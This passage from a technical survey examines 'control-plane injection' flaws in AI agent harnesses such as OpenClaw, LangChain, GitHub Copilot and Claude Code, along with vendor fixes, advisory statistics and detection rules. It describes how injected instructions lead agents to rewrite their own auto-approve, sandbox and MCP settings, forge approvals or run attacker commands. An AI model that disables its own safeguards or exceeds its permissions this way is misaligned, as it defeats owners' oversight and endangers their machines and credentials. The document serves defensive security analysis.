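
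The same mistake recurred in other chat commands. OSV's *OpenClaw* describes an `/allowlist` command that let a client with `operator.write` change who could contact the agent, even though only administrators could change that setting through a direct call. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.24. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) reported that some chat requests could again bypass the permission checks on approval and administrator commands, because the gateway treated them as if they came from an external messaging channel. Fixing one command at a time evidently didn't remove the cause. A sturdier design would pass the original sender's permissions through every internal call, so that each function can check them.

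### LangChain's reserved key

All the OpenClaw flaws required a login to exploit, but an attack using a flaw in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, could begin with text that an outsider wrote.

Agent software often serializes data, which means converting it from memory into text that can be stored or transmitted, and later converts it back. LangChain marks its own objects in this text with a reserved key, `lc`, to distinguish them from ordinary data. The key is in effect a provenance label showing that LangChain created the object.

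LangChain uses a key to mark trusted objects in serialized text, but a user's data could contain the same key. LangChain should have wrapped such data during serialization to mark it as plain content. According to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), two of its functions omitted that step, so LangChain treated the user's data as a trusted object when it loaded the text again (CVE-2025-68664).

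According to the advisory, the most common route is the model's response. An outsider's text can influence the model's answer and some of the extra fields that accompany it. If one of those fields contains the reserved key in the right structure, and the application serializes and reloads it while streaming or logging events, the planted data becomes an object. The final error happens in ordinary code, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model that the label is genuine.

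A false object could make LangChain read secrets, such as passwords for other services, from the application's environment variables, because the loading function allowed this by default. It could also create other objects with settings the attacker chose, some of which contacted a network address or accessed files as soon as they were created. LangChain already limited these objects to approved families of code.

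Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, says it went unnoticed for two and a half years. The researcher had been examining the function that loads data, since the damage occurs there, but the mistake was a missing step in the function that saves it. A reviewer who reads only the code that relies on a label may find nothing wrong with it.

Cyata also cites about 847 million downloads of LangChain, but the number of vulnerable applications could be far smaller. An application was exposed only if it used one of 12 patterns listed in the advisory, though several of these, such as message histories and event streaming, are ordinary features. CISA's note in the CVE record lists exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a public demonstration existed. The record's link for it leads to the advisory's own example. CISA wrote the note within a day of publication,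 when it was too early to know much about real attacks.

LangChain's developers added the missing step and tightened the loading function. It now accepts only objects on an allowlist, no longer reads secrets from the environment by default, and blocks a type of template that can run code. These limits reduce the damage if someone finds another way to pass off data as an object.

In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reported a way for planted data to avoid the wrapping step that LangChain uses for escaping, along with older parts of LangChain that still used an overly broad allowlist. Escaping can work fully when a deterministic parser reads the result, unlike when a model interprets it, but every piece of code that saves data has to escape it correctly. Applications that reduced each user's input to plain text before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed, because plain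 text has no keys for the parser to find.

### The presence of a field is not proof of its author

OpenClaw's node and LangChain's loader had the same flaw. Each assumed that the software's own code had set a field, because that code normally set it and the field was present. The `/approve` flaw is a variation in which the function correctly identified the internal client that called it but treated that client's authority as the sender's.

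Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, had a related flaw. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes an experimental feature that pauses a tool until a user or another system confirms the action. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge the confirmation. The framework did not check whether the agent had that tool, whether the tool needed confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched those in the original call. OSV's *Google-ADK Continuation Forgery* (2026) lists version 2.5.0 as the fix.

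To prevent these attacks, the software needs evidence that an outsider can't supply. A secret field name wouldn't be enough, since anyone can read the source code of all three products. The software can instead look up its own record, as OpenClaw's gateway now does, or check a cryptographic signature made with a key that neither the caller nor the agent holds. Even with these checks, it may apply a genuine approval to a different action. Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, tested released agent products and found some that did this.

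### Binding an approval to one action

An approval therefore has to name the exact action, the requester and the time. Suppose an approval record contains an action a, a requester p, a creation time t₀ and an expiry time t₁. The harness may use it to run action a′ for requester p′ at time t only if:

- a′ = a
- p′ = p
- t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁
- nobody has used the approval before

If the email assistant's owner agrees to send a contract to a supplier, the first condition stops the assistant from sending a different file or using a different address. The second stops another agent on the same system from using the approval. The time limit matters because the owner's reasons for agreeing on Monday may no longer hold on Friday. Single use stops the assistant from sending the contract twice. Kumar also proposes that the record name the person who approved the action, which would help expose a case like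 `/approve`, where the approver had no right to decide.

The harness must compare these values immediately before it acts, using the action it is about to perform. A comparison made when the owner clicks "approve" can't detect a later change.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shows how much the project has expanded its definition of an approval since February 2026. For a command on a node, an approval now covers the exact arguments, the working directory, any environment settings tied to the request, and, where applicable, the location of the program. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to identify the script file and refuses to run it if its contents change after approval. If it can't identify exactly one such file, it won't create the approval. A waiting request now also expires when a user closes or cancels the agent's turn, and a late "yes" can't restart it.

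OpenClaw calls its file checks "best-effort". They can miss a change to a second file that a script loads while it runs, because the script the owner approved stays the same. Checking every file that a program might load would require predicting what the program will do, so OpenClaw recommends sandboxing and separate machines where strong protection is necessary.

Exact binding also prompts the owner more often, which adds to confirmation fatigue. "Always allow" options reduce the number of prompts by making an approval reusable. For commands, OpenClaw now limits a reusable approval to the same arguments in the same directory, and it deactivated approvals saved before version 2026.8.1 that lacked the directory limit. For some external tools, however, a saved approval covers one agent and one tool but allows any arguments. That may be acceptable for a tool that searches documentation, but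 if the tool sends files, an outsider who influenced the agent could choose both the file and the recipient under an approval the owner gave.

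## Vulnerability reports: safety settings rewritten by the agent or the repository

A forged approval lets one action through, but changing the setting that requires approval lets every later action through. The change often carries over to later sessions because the harness saves its settings to disk. The harness may still apply the owner's settings exactly, even though an attacker wrote some of them.

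Coding agents are especially exposed because they write files in a project folder, and many harnesses read settings from that same folder so that a team can share them. An agent may therefore be able to edit the settings file that restricts it, and a downloaded project may already contain such a file.

### GitHub Copilot's auto-approve setting

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In mid-2025 its agent mode normally asked the developer before running a command, but it could create and change files in the open project without asking. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed this and looked for a project file that would give the agent more power. He found that one line in the project's settings file, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, turned off every confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's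 site, describes the attack:

1. An outsider plants instructions in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or an issue posted on the project.
2. The model follows them and adds the auto-approve line to the settings file, creating the file if necessary. The harness writes the change straight to disk.
3. The setting takes effect immediately, and Copilot stops asking for confirmation.
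4. The model runs a command that the outsider chose, on the developer's own machine.

If the setting had not been writable, the user would have had to confirm the command before the planted instructions could run it. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations included it, and the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Rehberger also hid the instructions in invisible characters. That version worked several times but was much less reliable, partly because models often refused to follow such text.

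Developers could review the agent's edits only after they had taken effect. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that Copilot saved each edit to disk before showing "keep" and "undo" buttons, so "keep" did nothing. The immediate saving was deliberate, because the agent often has to change several files step by step. GitHub's own tester used it to attack a different setting. Copilot can get extra tools from helper programs called MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers. A settings file holds the command that starts each server, so anyone who can change the file can choose a program to run. The tester planted instructions in an issue, the agent changed the command, and VS Code ran it before the tester could respond.

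Rehberger reported the flaw (CVE-2025-53773) on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, said it was already tracking it, and released a fix on 12 August. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025) credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk. Counting GitHub's tester, at least four people found the flaw at about the same time, so it was probably not hard to find. Microsoft recorded no exploitation and rated future attacks as less likely, though that assessment dates from the weeks around the fix.

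Microsoft classified the flaw as CWE-77, command injection, which describes the attack's final step. The writable setting fits CWE-15, external control of a configuration setting, much better. A search for CWE-15 would therefore miss one of the best-known examples of this kind of failure.

VS Code stopped letting the agent edit files outside the project. From version 1.104, the August 2025 release, agent mode also asks before changing certain sensitive files, according to GitHub (2025). Rehberger had suggested that a person should approve every edit. Microsoft's narrower fix interrupts developers less, but someone has to decide which files are sensitive. Rehberger had already told Microsoft about other such files, including a file of automated tasks that could lead to code execution. He also pointed out that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent might rewrite another's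 settings.

Rehberger found similar flaws in AMP Code and Amazon's Kiro, according to heise's *39C3*, a report on his talk at a hacker conference. Planted instructions could lead either agent to add a malicious MCP server to the project's configuration.

### OpenClaw's configuration tool

In OpenClaw, the agent can change settings through two operations of a gateway tool, `config.patch` and `config.apply`. This lets an owner switch models by asking the agent, but it also lets a misled agent directly change its own safeguards. The project had to fix this problem three times in less than a month.

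| Flaw | Settings the agent could change | Fixed in | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41349 | Approval for running commands | 2026.3.28 | Maintainers closed the reported route |
| CVE-2026-45001 | Sandbox policy, plugins, gateway login and encryption, MCP servers, some network and file protections | 2026.4.20 | A longer denylist |
| CVE-2026-45006 | Command execution, proxies, forwarding of credentials, the owner's policy controls and others | 2026.4.23 | An allowlist replaced the denylist |

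The March flaw closely resembles Copilot's. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026), the agent could silently disable approval for commands. GitHub's advisory records that the maintainers fixed the flaw on 27 March and explicitly decided not to dismiss the report under their trust model. They normally take no action on attacks that rely only on injected instructions, but this one bypassed a safeguard the owner had switched on.

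By April, the tool had a guard that refused an agent's changes to listed settings, but according to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), the list left out whole groups of settings. The maintainers also had to cover indirect changes to protected settings. OpenClaw lets an owner override some settings for a single agent and stores others as entries in a list, so the new guard had to recognize a forbidden change in either form.

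The next fix came three days later, going by the version numbers. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the hand-maintained denylist had not kept up as OpenClaw's configuration grew. An agent could still change settings such as where the software sent network traffic and credentials. These changes survived a restart, so an attacker only had to mislead the agent once.

Exploiting the two April flaws required a model with access to an owner-only tool. A stranger could not call the tool, but an agent working for the owner might read the stranger's text while the tool was available. OSV still rates the last flaw as high severity because OpenClaw's security model treats the AI model as untrusted, and the guard is the explicit boundary between the AI model and the owner.

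### Why a denylist of settings fails

Let S be all the settings in one version of a program, D the denylist and A the allowlist. The settings an agent may write are then:

- with a denylist: S ∖ D, meaning every setting that is not in D
- with an allowlist: S ∩ A, meaning only the settings that are also in A

If a developer forgets to list a new setting, a denylist leaves it open, whereas an allowlist keeps it closed. The same applies to the approval fields that callers could send to OpenClaw's gateway. A project that often adds settings will eventually forget one, and OpenClaw was releasing new versions every few days. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about wrong permissions also applies, because a gap in the denylist would probably go unnoticed until someone attacked it.

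Some dangerous settings are also hard to recognize. A flag named "auto-approve" is obvious, but a proxy address looks like routine network configuration, even though it can send the agent's traffic through an attacker's server. To write a complete denylist, maintainers would have to foresee what every setting could do, alone and in combination with others, whereas an allowlist requires them to understand only the few settings they permit.

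Miggo, which examined the code change, reports that the guard used to search each request for forbidden paths and now allows changes only to a short list of permitted paths. According to OSV, the agent may still adjust a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when a mention in a chat activates it. The harness rejects all other changes before they reach the gateway.

The permitted entries still carry some risk. A prompt setting is text that a model will read later, so an attacker who can write to it might leave instructions there for future sessions. The approval and sandbox settings, which the agent could no longer change, would still apply to any actions the agent took on those instructions.

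### Settings that arrive with a repository

The attacks on Copilot and OpenClaw work only if a model follows planted instructions. An attacker can avoid relying on the model by putting the dangerous settings directly in a repository (a project's folder of code and related files). When a developer downloads the repository and starts an agent there, the harness reads the settings before the model does anything. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* lists project files that specify which MCP servers Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI launch at startup.

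Coding agents usually guard against this with a trust dialog, which asks the developer whether to trust the folder. In Claude Code before version 2.1.53, a repository could prevent the dialog from appearing. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code read the permission mode from the repository's settings file before deciding whether to show the dialog. If the file selected `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code entered that mode without showing the dialog.

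*CVE-2026-33068*, a record from the Dutch cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL), classifies this flaw as CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. The flaw is a particularly clear case of control-plane injection because it only required the harness to read two things in the wrong order, and did not depend on a model misreading or obeying anything.

A later dispute concerned what a repository may do after the developer accepts the trust dialog. Utevsky's *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, tested a repository with two small settings files, one that defined an MCP server and one that approved it. As soon as the developer pressed Enter at the dialog, Claude Code started the server as an ordinary program with the developer's full privileges. The server could read login keys, cloud credentials and other projects on the same computer without the model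 first calling a tool.

Utevsky found that Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, like Claude Code, started a project's servers once the developer trusted the folder. In all four tools, the default answer was to trust it. Gemini CLI's dialog listed the servers by name, and Cursor CLI's warned about MCP servers without listing them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only about trusting the folder. An earlier Claude Code dialog had warned that the project could run code and had let the developer trust the folder with its servers disabled. Anthropic removed the warning and that option in version 2.1.

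Claude Code was stricter about some other settings. When Utevsky tested it, a project could not turn on auto mode, and an attempt to select `bypassPermissions` produced a red warning that defaulted to "No, exit". The settings that approve MCP servers had neither protection. Utevsky considers them more dangerous, because a server starts without the model deciding to use it. Anthropic replied that the settings operate on different surfaces, and that extra protection on one does not mean a boundary is missing on the other.

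Utevsky also lists three earlier patches for settings supplied by projects. In October 2025, Anthropic stopped MCP servers from starting before the trust dialog. In January 2026, it stopped project settings from redirecting Claude Code's network traffic to an attacker's address. The third patch was the March fix for `bypassPermissions`. Each patch dealt only with the reported setting and left projects free to supply most others, so Anthropic was in effect extending a denylist after each report.

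In more recent tests, Datadog Security Labs used a project setting to change where Claude Code 2.1.185 looked for programs. After the developer trusted the folder but before the first prompt, Claude Code ran a program named `git` from the repository instead of the real version-control tool. A reviewer looking for settings about permissions could easily overlook one about search paths.

Claude Code can't show the trust dialog in continuous integration (CI), which many projects use to check each proposed code change automatically, because it has no terminal there. Anthropic's official GitHub add-on also enabled a project's MCP servers automatically. An outsider could therefore define an MCP server in a proposed change and have the CI machine start it. When Adversa tried this in its own test repository, the MCP server sent the machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an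 outside address. A real attacker's gain would depend on whether the pipeline runs the agent on unreviewed changes and which credentials the pipeline holds.

Attackers have used agent configuration files in real attacks. The Hacker News reports that a worm called Miasma planted such files in a Microsoft Azure repository, so that its code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub responded by disabling 73 affected Microsoft repositories. The report shows that the general method is practical, but it doesn't establish that Miasma used the same approval settings as TrustFall.

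### When the prompt names the wrong file

The argument over responsibility intensified in July 2026 with *GhostApproval*, a study of six coding assistants by the cloud security company Wiz. The study used symbolic links, an old feature of Unix file systems. A symbolic link looks like a file but points to another one, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file.

Wiz created a repository containing a symbolic link that looked like a harmless file, such as a project settings file. The link pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that allow login to the developer's computer. The repository also contained instructions to add text to the harmless-looking file. When the developer told the agent to set up the project, the agent followed these instructions and changed the sensitive file instead.

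| Tool | Result in Wiz's tests | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote the file, then offered to undo the change | Fixed in May |
| Google Antigravity | Asked permission but showed the link's name | Fixed in May |
| Cursor | Asked permission but showed the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Claude Code | Asked permission but showed the link's name | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |
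| Windsurf | Wrote the file before showing "accept" and "reject" | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Augment | Wrote the file without asking | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

The sensitive file can also be the agent's own configuration. In one Claude Code test, the model's reasoning correctly identified the link's target as the Claude settings file, but the prompt showed the developer only the harmless name. Adversa AI had described a related attack, SymJack, in which a repository's configuration files are empty when the developer decides whether to trust it, so inspecting them at that point would reveal nothing malicious. The developer later approves what looks like an ordinary file copy, but the copy installs malicious settings.

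Anthropic said the case was outside its threat model because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that Claude Code had gained a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz's results list version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, which should already have had the warning, and neither company's published account explains the mismatch. Both agree that current versions warn the developer, so they now disagree mostly about who is responsible when a warning is missing.

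There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's boundary. Building or testing a software project usually runs its code with the developer's privileges, so trusting a malicious project is dangerous even without an AI agent. Teams also have legitimate reasons to share MCP servers and permissions through a repository. If the harness asked again about every setting, it would add to confirmation fatigue. With a single decision about the folder, users at least know where they need to be careful.

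Wiz objects that a person can't meaningfully consent based on false information. The developer approved an edit to one file, and the harness edited another. This violates the condition that an approval must match the action the harness performs (a′ = a in the earlier notation). Trusting the folder doesn't fix the mismatch, because the second prompt exists for people who want to check individual edits in folders they already trust. Amazon, Google and Cursor therefore had the better argument on GhostApproval, and Anthropic's warning gives developers the information Wiz said they needed.

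Anthropic's argument is stronger for TrustFall. The harness did what Anthropic says folder trust permits, and Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but objects to the dialog's wording. The dialog said that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A developer could reasonably take "here" to mean only that folder, but an MCP server could reach files far outside it. The argument that the user consented is even weaker in CI, where nobody answers a dialog, although the pipeline's owner did choose to run an agent on other people's changes.

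Vendors do not agree on what counts as a vulnerability once a developer has trusted a workspace. The Hacker News describes another Amazon Q flaw, CVE-2026-12957, in which a malicious repository could load a configuration file and run commands after the developer trusted the workspace. Amazon gave that behavior a vulnerability number, whereas Anthropic treated very similar behavior in Claude Code as intended. A comparison of the two products' published vulnerabilities would partly reflect this difference in policy.

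### How current tools protect their settings

A harness can guard a settings file against changes, or it can ignore dangerous values that come from a place outsiders can write to. Claude Code now does some of both. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code ignores `bypassPermissions` and auto mode when a project's settings files select them, but it still accepts other permission modes. A repository's settings can therefore make a terminal session start in `acceptEdits`, which automatically approves file edits inside the project and common commands for moving and deleting files there.

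Claude Code ignores all settings files for a few especially dangerous options. One of them turns off the prompt before a command that might delete a home directory. It works only if the user sets it in the environment that launches Claude Code, so neither a repository nor an agent editing settings files can enable it.

Claude Code also keeps a list of protected paths, which includes its own settings folder, MCP server definitions, VS Code's settings folder and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. An "allow" rule in a settings file can't approve writes to these paths in advance, because the harness checks the path before it reads the allow rules. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about the write. In auto mode, it sends the write to a second model, called the classifier, and in `bypassPermissions` mode it lets the write through. If a path outside the list links to a protected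 file, Claude Code asks the user instead of the classifier.

Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In many sessions, a classifier model therefore decides whether the agent may edit its own settings, and an attacker can look for wording that the classifier accepts. For stricter protection, users can turn on a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse to change settings files in every mode. In manual mode, when the agent tries to edit its settings folder, the prompt can offer to allow all such edits for the rest of the session, so a user who answers hastily may approve much more than the change on the screen.

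The list of protected paths is a denylist and, like most denylists, has gaps. It includes the settings folders of VS Code and another code editor but not `.codex` or `.gemini`, which, according to Mindgard, hold the server definitions for Codex and Gemini CLI. In `acceptEdits` mode, the list would not stop Claude Code from changing those files, which is the cross-agent problem Rehberger described in 2025.

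VS Code asks before an agent edits sensitive files, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that terminal commands and other tools may change the same files, and that auto-approval modes can skip the check. Once the developer trusts a project, its MCP servers can also start without a separate prompt. Microsoft advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode and inspect such files first.

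According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the setting that approves every tool now applies across all projects, and VS Code shows a warning when someone first enables it. Copilot sessions on the user's machine take approvals for commands and web addresses from the user's settings, not the project's. Microsoft says automatic approval of terminal commands is a convenience and not a security boundary, because the software can misread commands, and recommends a sandbox or container when planted instructions are a concern.

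Snowflake also protects files by name. Its *Permission modes* describes defaults that allow edits to most files but require the user's approval for changes to VS Code settings, version-control data and files that control how a project is built. The last matching pattern applies, so a broad pattern that a user adds later could cancel one of these protections.

An allowlist of files would rarely suit a coding agent, which has to create files whose names nobody can predict. An allowlist of the settings that a project may supply is more realistic, because the vendor defines every setting. As a step in that direction, Utevsky recommends that only the user, an administrator or the command line be able to supply settings that can start programs or approve tools. Claude Code already lets administrators impose such limits through managed settings, which override every file in a repository, but few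 organizations seem to do this. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the company had not often seen secure managed configurations and had more often seen the opposite.

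## Collections of advisories and source-code audits

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 OpenClaw advisories that appeared between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the software that contained the flaw. The paper's categories were not designed around control fields, so the last column of this table gives only the nearest connection to control fields in the flaws described.

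| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | Connection to control fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% | Some, such as changes to approval policy |
| Channel input | 119 | 25.3% | Many, mostly sender identities |
| Command policy engine | 77 | 16.4% | Few; most flaws lie in how it reads commands |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | Few; mostly file, network and browser flaws |
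| Container boundary (the sandbox) | 39 | 8.3% | Some, such as settings that weaken the sandbox |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Some; outsiders' text loads with the owner's authority |
| Agent context | 11 | 2.3% | Some, such as missing provenance labels |
| Three smaller categories | 6 | 1.3% | Unclear |

### Which advisories involve control fields

Channel input has the clearest connection. It covers the code that receives messages from Telegram, Slack and other chat services and checks each sender against the owner's allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues give a finer breakdown only for an earlier set of 190 advisories from February, 35 of which concerned this code:

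- 13 let a sender pass the allowlist check with a name that users can change.
- 10 involved missing or faulty checks that a message really came from the chat service.
- 12 involved leaked credentials or outside content that reached the agent unfiltered.

On Nextcloud Talk, for example, every account has a permanent ID and a display name. OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so anyone who changed their display name to "alice" gained the access meant for Alice. The Telegram code made the same mistake with usernames, which can pass to a new owner. Its developers had written a test to confirm that usernames worked, and the fix reversed the test's expected result. Each chat service had its own code for identifying senders, which helps explain why the mistake recurred.

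Suwansathit and colleagues call changeable identities the single recurring root cause in this category, but such identities account for only 13 of the 35 advisories in their breakdown. The researchers give no comparable figure for the 84 later advisories.

Most flaws in the command policy engine, which decides which commands may run without approval, were errors in interpreting a command's text. For instance, an attacker could shorten a forbidden option to an abbreviation that the program accepted but the policy check did not recognize. This falls outside control-plane injection because the attacker changed neither the policy nor any record of the owner's approval.

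Three February advisories from other categories also describe control-plane injection. In the gateway, a client with a stolen login token could rewrite the list of programs that needed no approval. In the sandbox code, OpenClaw passed settings to the container software without checking them, so an agent able to write to the configuration could remove its own isolation. When one agent session sent a message to another, the message arrived with the role "user", as if a person had typed it.

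OpenClaw fixed the mislabeled messages by adding a provenance field that marks each one as coming from an external user, another session or the internal system. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that outsiders can't spoof this field because the software rejects any other value. But an outsider who could write the field would choose one of the three accepted values, so preventing spoofing depends on controlling which code may write it.

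Together with the 13 advisories about changeable names, these three make 16 of 190, or about 8%. Adding the 10 about unverified messages brings the total to 26, or about 14%. The true share may well be higher, because nobody has published a similar breakdown of the 40 gateway advisories in the February set.

Advisories can be hard to interpret, even for careful readers. Suwansathit and colleagues cite GHSA-gv46 for the rewritten approval list, but GitHub describes a forged `approved` field in what appears to be the same advisory. Both mechanisms are forms of control-plane injection, though they need different fixes.

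Counting flaws one by one can also understate the danger. Suwansathit and colleagues used the published fixes to work out how an attacker might get the login that most of OpenClaw's approval flaws required. A misled agent connects to a gateway address chosen by the attacker and sends its login token. The attacker then logs in, rewrites the approval list and runs commands. Each flaw had its own advisory, but no single advisory would alert a reader to the whole attack.

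### Counts that follow researchers' attention

OpenClaw became famous within days of its relaunch in January 2026, which attracted security researchers. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by mid-February, another 150 appeared by the end of that month, and 247 more by 15 April. A less popular harness might have just as many flaws but almost no advisories, because fewer researchers would have examined it.

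In the February set, the command policy engine was the largest category, at 24.2%. By April its count had risen from 46 to 77, but it had dropped to third because researchers had reported so many flaws in other categories. The 2.3% for agent context is probably too low, because the maintainers' policy is to set aside reports of injected instructions alone.

Other ways of categorizing vulnerabilities can obscure control-plane injection. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's vulnerabilities into six groups, one of which is "Approval System Bypass". The four CVEs in that group mostly concern commands that OpenClaw interpreted differently when it checked them and when it ran them. A flaw that let a client simply declare itself an administrator, which is a very direct form of control-plane injection, is in the authentication group instead. The paper also cites trackers with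 just over 100 advisories by April 2026, compared with 470 in the larger study. The counts differ because trackers use different rules for what to include.

### Testing detection rules on later flaws

If flaws of this kind leave recognizable traces in source code, developers could search for them before an attacker does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* using static analysis, which examines code without running it. Their system, ClawAudit, adds rules for agent software to two existing tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep looks for code that fits a template. CodeQL turns a program into a database and queries it, for example to find functions that open a file without first checking its location.

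They built the test in four steps:

1. They collected all 602 OpenClaw advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026.
2. For each one, they looked up the code change that fixed the flaw and downloaded the affected files as they stood just before it. They dropped 130 advisories whose fix they couldn't recover and 26 with no suitable code, which left 446.
3. They split these by date. They used the 229 advisories from before 1 April to write 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries.
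4. Once the rules were final, they ran them a single time on the 217 later advisories.

Splitting the advisories by date exposes rules that match only known flaws. A rule that looks for the exact function names in old advisories could score perfectly on those but would fail on new ones.

| Tool | Later flaws detected with standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
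| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The expanded rule sets detected 65.5% and 79.0% of the older advisories, so performance hardly changed on flaws the researchers hadn't seen. This is good evidence that the rules describe recurring mistakes in OpenClaw. It doesn't show that they would work on another harness, whose developers may have different habits and use different function names. The study also doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, since both draw on largely the same advisories.

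The detection figures also rest on a lenient criterion. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if any rule raised an alarm anywhere in a file that the fix later changed. A fix often moves code around, so requiring an exact line match would miss good detections, but matching by file also counts alarms about unrelated problems. The test included no comparable files without a known flaw, so nobody can tell how many of the 163 detections would have occurred by chance. Running the same rules on each file after its fix would help, since a rule that had found the real flaw should usually stop raising an alarm.

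This objection matters in practice because the tools raise so many false alarms. On the whole OpenClaw repository as of 5 June, Semgrep with the added rules raised 3,473 alarms in production code and CodeQL raised 3,756, or about one for every four or five files. A reviewer checked 25 alarms from each tool and found that 3 of the 25 were correct for each, a precision of 12%. Because the samples were so small, the true precision of either tool could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An alarm counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule was meant to detect, which doesn't establish that anyone could exploit it.

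All six correct alarms in the sample came from narrow rules, not from the broad ones that raised the most alarms. A team with limited time would do better to start with the narrow rules than to run the whole set. Two of the six alarms concern control fields fairly directly. One came from a rule that looks for an authorization function that allows requests by default, and the other from a rule that looks for a sandbox that is off by default.

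### Rules for data that reaches a control field

Those two rules find weak defaults. They don't follow an outsider's data into a field. A few other ClawAudit rules come closer:

- One family looks for outside input that reaches a program's environment variables, which can change what an approved command does.
- Another looks for a project folder's name inside the system prompt. Whoever named the folder could put text where the model expects the developer's instructions.
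- A third covers the code that writes an agent's memory, where a stranger's text may later return as trusted context.

None of the rule families that Zhang and colleagues list specifically traces a caller's input into an approval flag, a permission setting or a sender field. Their results by weakness class give only indirect evidence. These figures cover all 446 advisories, including those used to write the rules:

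| Weakness class | Advisories | Semgrep with added rules | CodeQL with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-15, external control of a setting | 10 | 80% | 70% |
| CWE-290, bypass of authentication by spoofing | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | 77 | 58% | 81% |
| CWE-184, incomplete denylist | 16 | 38% | 50% |

The 80% for CWE-15 doesn't mean that a rule recognized eight writable settings, because any alarm in the right file counts. Zhang and colleagues report separate results only for classes with at least five advisories, which excludes CWE-642, CWE-807 and CWE-915, the other three classes that best fit control-plane injection. Such flaws may still be present under other labels, just as the Copilot auto-approve flaw was recorded as command injection.

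The score for incomplete denylists is low because when a developer forgets to list a dangerous setting, the remaining code looks exactly like correct code. Writing a rule to catch the omission would require knowing what the list should have contained, which OpenClaw's own maintainers had not foreseen.

Catching the forged `approved` field directly would require taint analysis, which traces data through a program. The analyst specifies where untrusted data enters (the sources), where it must not arrive unchecked (the sinks), and which code makes it safe. In OpenClaw, the source would be the caller's parameters, the sink would be the approval field that the node reads, and the gateway's lookup of its own approval record would make the data safe. An analysis tool would then report every path from source to sink that avoids the lookup.

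Zhang and colleagues recommend taint analysis designed for agents, whose sources include tool outputs, stored memories and the model's own arguments. They also found that scale is a problem, since 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, including several that perform taint analysis, each failed to finish within four hours on the full OpenClaw repository. Their own queries took seconds to minutes, largely because most check only whether a function contains a suitable safeguard.

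Even a fast taint rule would miss some attacks. If the model mistakes part of an email's body for the sender's name, no line of code copies the text from one field to the other, so there is no path to report. An agent that edits its own settings poses the opposite problem, because the path from the model's output to the configuration file exists by design. Only a written policy can determine which settings the model may change.

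### Headings in the public catalogues

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers much of control-plane injection under several headings. The closest match for safety flags and permission settings is "Modify AI Agent Configuration". MITRE notes that such a change can outlast the agent that made it and affect every agent that shares the configuration file. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw in February, it placed this technique under "Defense Evasion" and rated it "Demonstrated", one level below "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in practice. It listed the mitigations as still under investigation.

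Forged provenance is harder to find. The same investigation noted that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and add-ons' output in one memory with no trust levels, and filed this under "AI Agent Context Poisoning". It also described a web page that imitated the special markers in a model's input to trigger a tool, and classified this as prompt injection. In July, MITRE (2026) expanded the entry "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" to cover false annotations and other descriptions a tool gives of itself. All of these can involve a false label, but the headings group them by where the attacker's text enters or what it does afterward.

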